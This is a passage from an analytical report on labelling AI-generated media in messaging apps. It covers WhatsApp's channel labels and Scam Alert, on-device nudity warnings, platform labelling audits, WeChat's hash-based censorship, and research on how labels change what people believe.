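A WhatsApp channel is a one-way broadcast where administrators post and followers read. In August 2026, WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing an AI content label for channels* described an unfinished feature that lets administrators mark their posts as AI-generated. Some beta testers had it by the end of that month, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android*. The administrator posts the media, presses on it and chooses "Add AI content label". Everyone who sees the post then sees a small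 tag, which the administrator cannot remove. WhatsApp may also detect AI-generated media and add the tag itself.

WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* describes the later iPhone version, which was gradually released to beta testers and possibly some users of the regular app. At the time, WhatsApp had not said which countries the label applied to or when the release would expand, and it appears not to have announced a general release since.

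A notice in WhatsApp tells administrators that channels in their country must label AI content. Mendes, in *WhatsApp channel admins will soon get the ability to flag AI-generated media*, connects this with the EU transparency rules that took effect in August. WhatsApp's definition is broader than the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes. It covers any media "made or edited using AI tools", which WABetaInfo takes to include minor refinements. Read literally, it would cover any photograph that a phone had sharpened with AI. Administrators add the label after posting, so it also seems a poor fit for India's rule, which requires a declaration before publication.

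WhatsApp can label channel posts automatically because it can see them. When it introduced channels in 2023, WhatsApp said they are not end-to-end encrypted by default. According to its privacy policy for channels (WhatsApp, 2025), the company collects the posts, usually stores them for up to 30 days, and uses classifiers and human reviewers to look for violations. Private messages remain end-to-end encrypted, as do Status updates, which disappear after 24 hours.

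WhatsApp could examine the candidate video on a server and label it for every follower if someone posted it to a channel, but could do neither if that person sent it to the group of 300. Followers can forward channel posts to private chats unless the administrator prevents it, and WABetaInfo does not mention whether the label stays on forwarded posts.

### Scam Alert

Scam Alert works inside encrypted chats. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, began a limited test in August 2026 and released the feature generally on 8 December. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* that the release is starting in countries where English is widely spoken and that more languages will follow in 2027.

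Users turn on WhatsApp's scam alerts in their account settings, and the phone then downloads a small machine-learning model. Meta trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported. The model analyses the wording and structure of incoming messages from people outside the user's contacts. If the messages resemble a known kind of scam, the app pauses the chat and shows a notice that begins "This may be a scam" (Starks, 2026, *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*). The notice also shows where the sender is messaging from and which groups the sender and user share.

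The recipient can block and report the sender, or mark the chat as trusted, which stops further warnings in that chat. Recipients who mark a chat as trusted can also choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages received, to help improve the model. The sender never sees the warning.

#### What leaves the phone

According to Meta, no message content leaves the phone unless the user chooses to send it. The phone does send counts of the warnings shown and the user's responses to them. It sends these counts to a trusted execution environment at random times, through a relay that hides the phone's internet address. Software there combines the counts from many phones, withholds results from groups that are too small, and adds random noise before Meta receives the totals.

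The noise provides a guarantee called differential privacy. Take any two sets of data, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results. The system *M* must satisfy

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the totals look almost the same whether or not a particular person received a warning. If ε were 0.1 and δ negligible, one person's data could raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

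Meta therefore learns almost nothing about any one chat, although a very strict reading of Muffett's one-bit test would still count the totals as a leak. Knodel and colleagues objected instead that such statistics use people's messages for a purpose those people did not request. Someone who turns on Scam Alert has asked for warnings, and may not realise that her phone also contributes to statistics about those warnings.

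#### Checking the model

Critics of client-side scanning worry that somebody could secretly change what a scanner looks for. Meta's design makes this harder. Before Meta distributes a model, the internet company Cloudflare signs a fingerprint of the model's files, which then goes into a public log whose entries nobody can alter or delete. The app does not load a model that fails these checks. Phones also request models anonymously, so the server cannot send a different one to a particular person.

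Meta publishes the models so that researchers can test whether they respond to anything besides scams. Users can turn on a log of which messages were flagged and which version of the model flagged them. These measures would make it very hard to target one dissident in secret. They would not stop Meta from openly giving everyone a different model. Researchers might also miss a hidden second purpose, just as an auditor could have missed one in the altered hashing models described earlier.

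Meta's account gives no accuracy figure, and Pogorelec notes that legitimate messages can trigger a warning. Meta plans to estimate the false positive rate partly from how often people trust a sender after a warning. But a victim who believes the scammer will press the same button as someone who received a false warning.

### Warnings about nude pictures

Apple, Google and Instagram already analyse pictures on the phone to warn about nudity. Their software blurs a picture that seems to contain it and lets the recipient decide whether to look. Instagram's version also covers pictures that teenagers send, as iTnews' *Insta's AI finds nudes in encrypted DMs* explains.

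| Warning | How it is switched on | What leaves the phone, according to the company | Published accuracy or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Alert | The user turns it on | Approximate totals, plus any messages the user chooses to send | None |
| Instagram | On by default for teenagers, optional for adults | The picture, but only if someone reports it | Some figures on use |
| Apple | On by default for children under 13, optional for adults | Neither the picture nor the result | Apparently none |
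| Google Messages | On by default for under-18s, optional for adults | Neither the picture nor the result | Apparently none |

Instagram's warning no longer runs in encrypted chats because the app stopped offering them. Instagram had offered end-to-end encryption as an option since 2023 but removed it on 8 May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. Meta said few people had used it.

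In July 2025 Meta announced that 99% of users had kept Instagram's nudity warning on, and that more than 40% of the blurred pictures people received in June had stayed blurred. These figures suggest that people tolerate the feature, but they do not show how many nude pictures it missed or how many harmless ones it blurred. A wrongly blurred holiday photograph that the recipient never opened would count towards the 40%.

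Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, welcomed Instagram's warning but asked Meta for more information on its long-term effectiveness and use. It has also cited Apple's version as large-scale evidence that checks on the device can work without weakening encryption. However, eSafety complained that Apple's warning does not stop people from sharing illegal material or let the company ban their accounts. Apple has kept this on-device warning, although it withdrew its 2021 plan to report matches with known abuse images.

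Nudity warnings could help with one kind of harmful synthetic media without identifying it as synthetic. If a boy sends a "nudified" picture of a classmate to a group chat, the software can blur it because it shows nudity, regardless of how he made it. But anyone in the group can still choose to open the picture, so the warning protects unwilling viewers much better than it protects the girl.

### Turning a warning into a synthetic media label

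These features show that an encrypted app can run a model on a phone and display the result only to its user. To label synthetic media, Meta would have to change most other parts of Scam Alert. The model analyses text, but the candidate video is pictures and sound. It also checks only messages from people outside the user's contacts, and many voters would receive the video from a friend. Checking every message could catch fakes that friends pass on, but it would also produce many more wrong warnings.

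Phones already run models that detect nudity in pictures. Recipients can usually see whether these models are right, but they often cannot tell whether AI made a picture. Their reactions would therefore be a poor guide to an AI-image detector's accuracy, and their reports would be less useful as training data.

Meta describes Scam Alert's model as small enough to run on a phone and simple enough to publish. The most accurate AI-content detectors in recent tests ran on data-centre processors, and publishing one would let forgers test their fakes against it. Meta accepts the same risk with scammers, and has said it will invite researchers to report ways to systematically evade the model.

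A label based on Content Credentials would need no model and could come close to what California requires from 2027. But it might not satisfy a duty to disclose if, like Scam Alert, it stayed off until users found the setting in a menu.

### Labelling on platforms that can see everything

Public social networks can examine every file on their servers, so their record shows how well labelling works when encryption is not an obstacle. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool but none made with other companies' tools. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with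 their own tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Much of the failure came from mismatched metadata. IPTC explains that OpenAI and Google recorded AI generation in Content Credentials but used different versions of the standard. Meta wrote the same information in an older type of photo metadata, without a C2PA signature.

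| Tool | How it marked its files | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content Credentials, simpler form | Recognised | Recognised | Apparently not read |
| Google | Content Credentials, more complex form | Recognised | Not recognised | Apparently not read |
| Meta AI | Ordinary photo metadata | Not recognised | Recognised | Recognised in some cases |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the marks of two of the three toolmakers, which would explain why both scored 67%. The device used to upload a file also affected the result. IPTC recommends that toolmakers write both kinds of metadata so that more platforms can recognise their files.

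Encryption caused none of these failures, so giving a messaging company access to its users' messages would not have fixed them. An encrypted app that checks files on the phone would miss the same ones if it read only one format. Software that recognises all the common formats would fix this, and it would work equally well on the phone.

The audits do not predict how many labels an encrypted app would show. Indicator made its files with well-known tools from companies that had promised to mark them, and posted them to platforms that had promised to label them, but fakes in private chats often arrive without marks. The published figures also cover only AI-generated files, so they do not show how often platforms label real photographs by mistake.

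### WeChat's list of banned images

WeChat is not end-to-end encrypted, so its operator can read every message and check pictures against a list of political images. In 2019 Jeffrey Knockel and Ruohan Xiong of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported how the app filtered pictures sent by users with accounts registered in mainland China. WeChat computed a cryptographic hash of each picture and looked it up in a list while delivering the message. If the hash was on the list, WeChat did not deliver the picture.

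WeChat expanded its list of banned pictures by checking unfamiliar ones after delivering them. Its servers examined any text in the picture and compared the picture with banned images. If WeChat judged the picture sensitive, it added the hash to the list and blocked later copies. The researchers found that WeChat censored images in response to news, including the arrest of a Huawei executive and the US-China trade dispute.

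A year later, Knockel and other Citizen Lab researchers sent politically sensitive files between WeChat accounts registered outside China, and WeChat delivered them. When the researchers then sent the same files to an account registered in China, WeChat blocked them, although no Chinese account had handled them before. Users abroad were therefore helping to build a censorship list without knowing it.

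The WeChat case is strong evidence that a hash list can be used for political censorship and can grow quickly. It is weaker evidence that a government would take over a scanner built for another purpose, because WeChat operates under Chinese law and political filtering was an intended use of its system. The treatment of users abroad comes closer to function creep, since they had no reason to expect WeChat to use their files to censor other people.

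On an end-to-end encrypted service, a phone could compare pictures with such a list, but the company could not collect new entries from private chats in the same way. It would need user reports, outside sources or phones that sent it unfamiliar pictures.

### What labels do to belief

Even an accurate label helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) studied this with focus groups and a large survey.

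The five focus groups had 18 participants, 12 from EU countries and six from the United States. Many liked the idea of labels and thought they would be especially useful to people like elderly relatives. Half said they would see a picture more negatively if it had a label. Participants disagreed about pictures that AI had only edited, and half worried that whoever controlled the labels would abuse that power.

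After the researchers explained three ways of deciding what to label, many participants preferred using metadata to using a detector or relying on users' honesty. Some were surprised at how easily people can remove metadata. Half thought leaving an AI image unlabelled was worse than labelling a real one as AI, mainly because the unlabelled image could misinform people. One group worried that falsely labelling real historical photographs might lead people to doubt events such as the Holocaust.

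#### The survey

In April 2025 the researchers showed 1,354 people the same 24 simulated social media posts, each with a claim and a picture. Half the claims were true and half false, and each half had six real photographs and six AI-generated images. For each post, participants said whether they believed the claim and how confident they were.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw no labels, and the second saw a label on every AI-generated image. In the third group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, with some AI images left unlabelled and some real photographs labelled as AI-generated. Both AI images and real photographs appeared with true and false claims, so the researchers could tell whether labels made people better judges of the claims or merely more suspicious of AI images.

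Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as lawmakers hope. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

Variations on the candidate's story illustrate all three results. A label on the fake announcement should make voters more doubtful of it. But if a rival circulated a genuine recording of her withdrawal from an earlier race as if it were new, the lack of a label might make the false claim more convincing. And if her campaign used AI to translate a real speech, a correct label might make voters doubt what she actually said.

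If labels on AI images make readers more likely to believe unlabelled false posts, that harm could outweigh the labels' benefit even if it were much smaller for each post. In a made-up example, 100 false posts circulate, 10 with AI images and 90 with real photographs taken out of context. Labels reduce the chance that a reader believes each AI post from 60% to 40%, but raise the chance for each other post from 50% to 53%. On average, a reader who saw all 100 posts would believe 51 without labels and nearly 52 with labels.

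#### Other experiments

Researchers found a similar problem with fact-checking warnings, called the implied truth effect. When some false stories carry a warning, people are more likely to believe those without one, perhaps because they assume someone has checked them. According to the research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. An in-app note that unlabelled pictures may still be synthetic might therefore not be enough.

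The same review describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues told participants that human-written Airbnb profiles were written by either a person or AI. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of both. Most chats contain such a mixture, so an AI label could make people trust an honest AI-assisted picture less.

A label's wording also affects what people infer from it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with how something was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. The campaign's translated speech could fairly be labelled "AI generated", but not "deepfake" or "manipulated". In two experiments with deepfake videos, warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because viewers could not reliably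 tell them apart.

A label may also do little to stop people from passing a fake on. In its survey of earlier experiments, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that labels giving only a picture's AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels that mentioned possible harm, with or without AI origin, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. An app that reads only provenance data cannot provide such a label, because someone would need to assess the content, as fact-checkers do when they list a picture as false.

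Höltervennhoff and colleagues used simulated public posts and told participants to look for false claims. Members of a private group usually aren't doing that, and they often know who sent the video. A voter might ignore a label because she trusts the friend who forwarded the clip, or she might ask that friend about it. Readers of a stranger's post can rarely ask the person who posted it.
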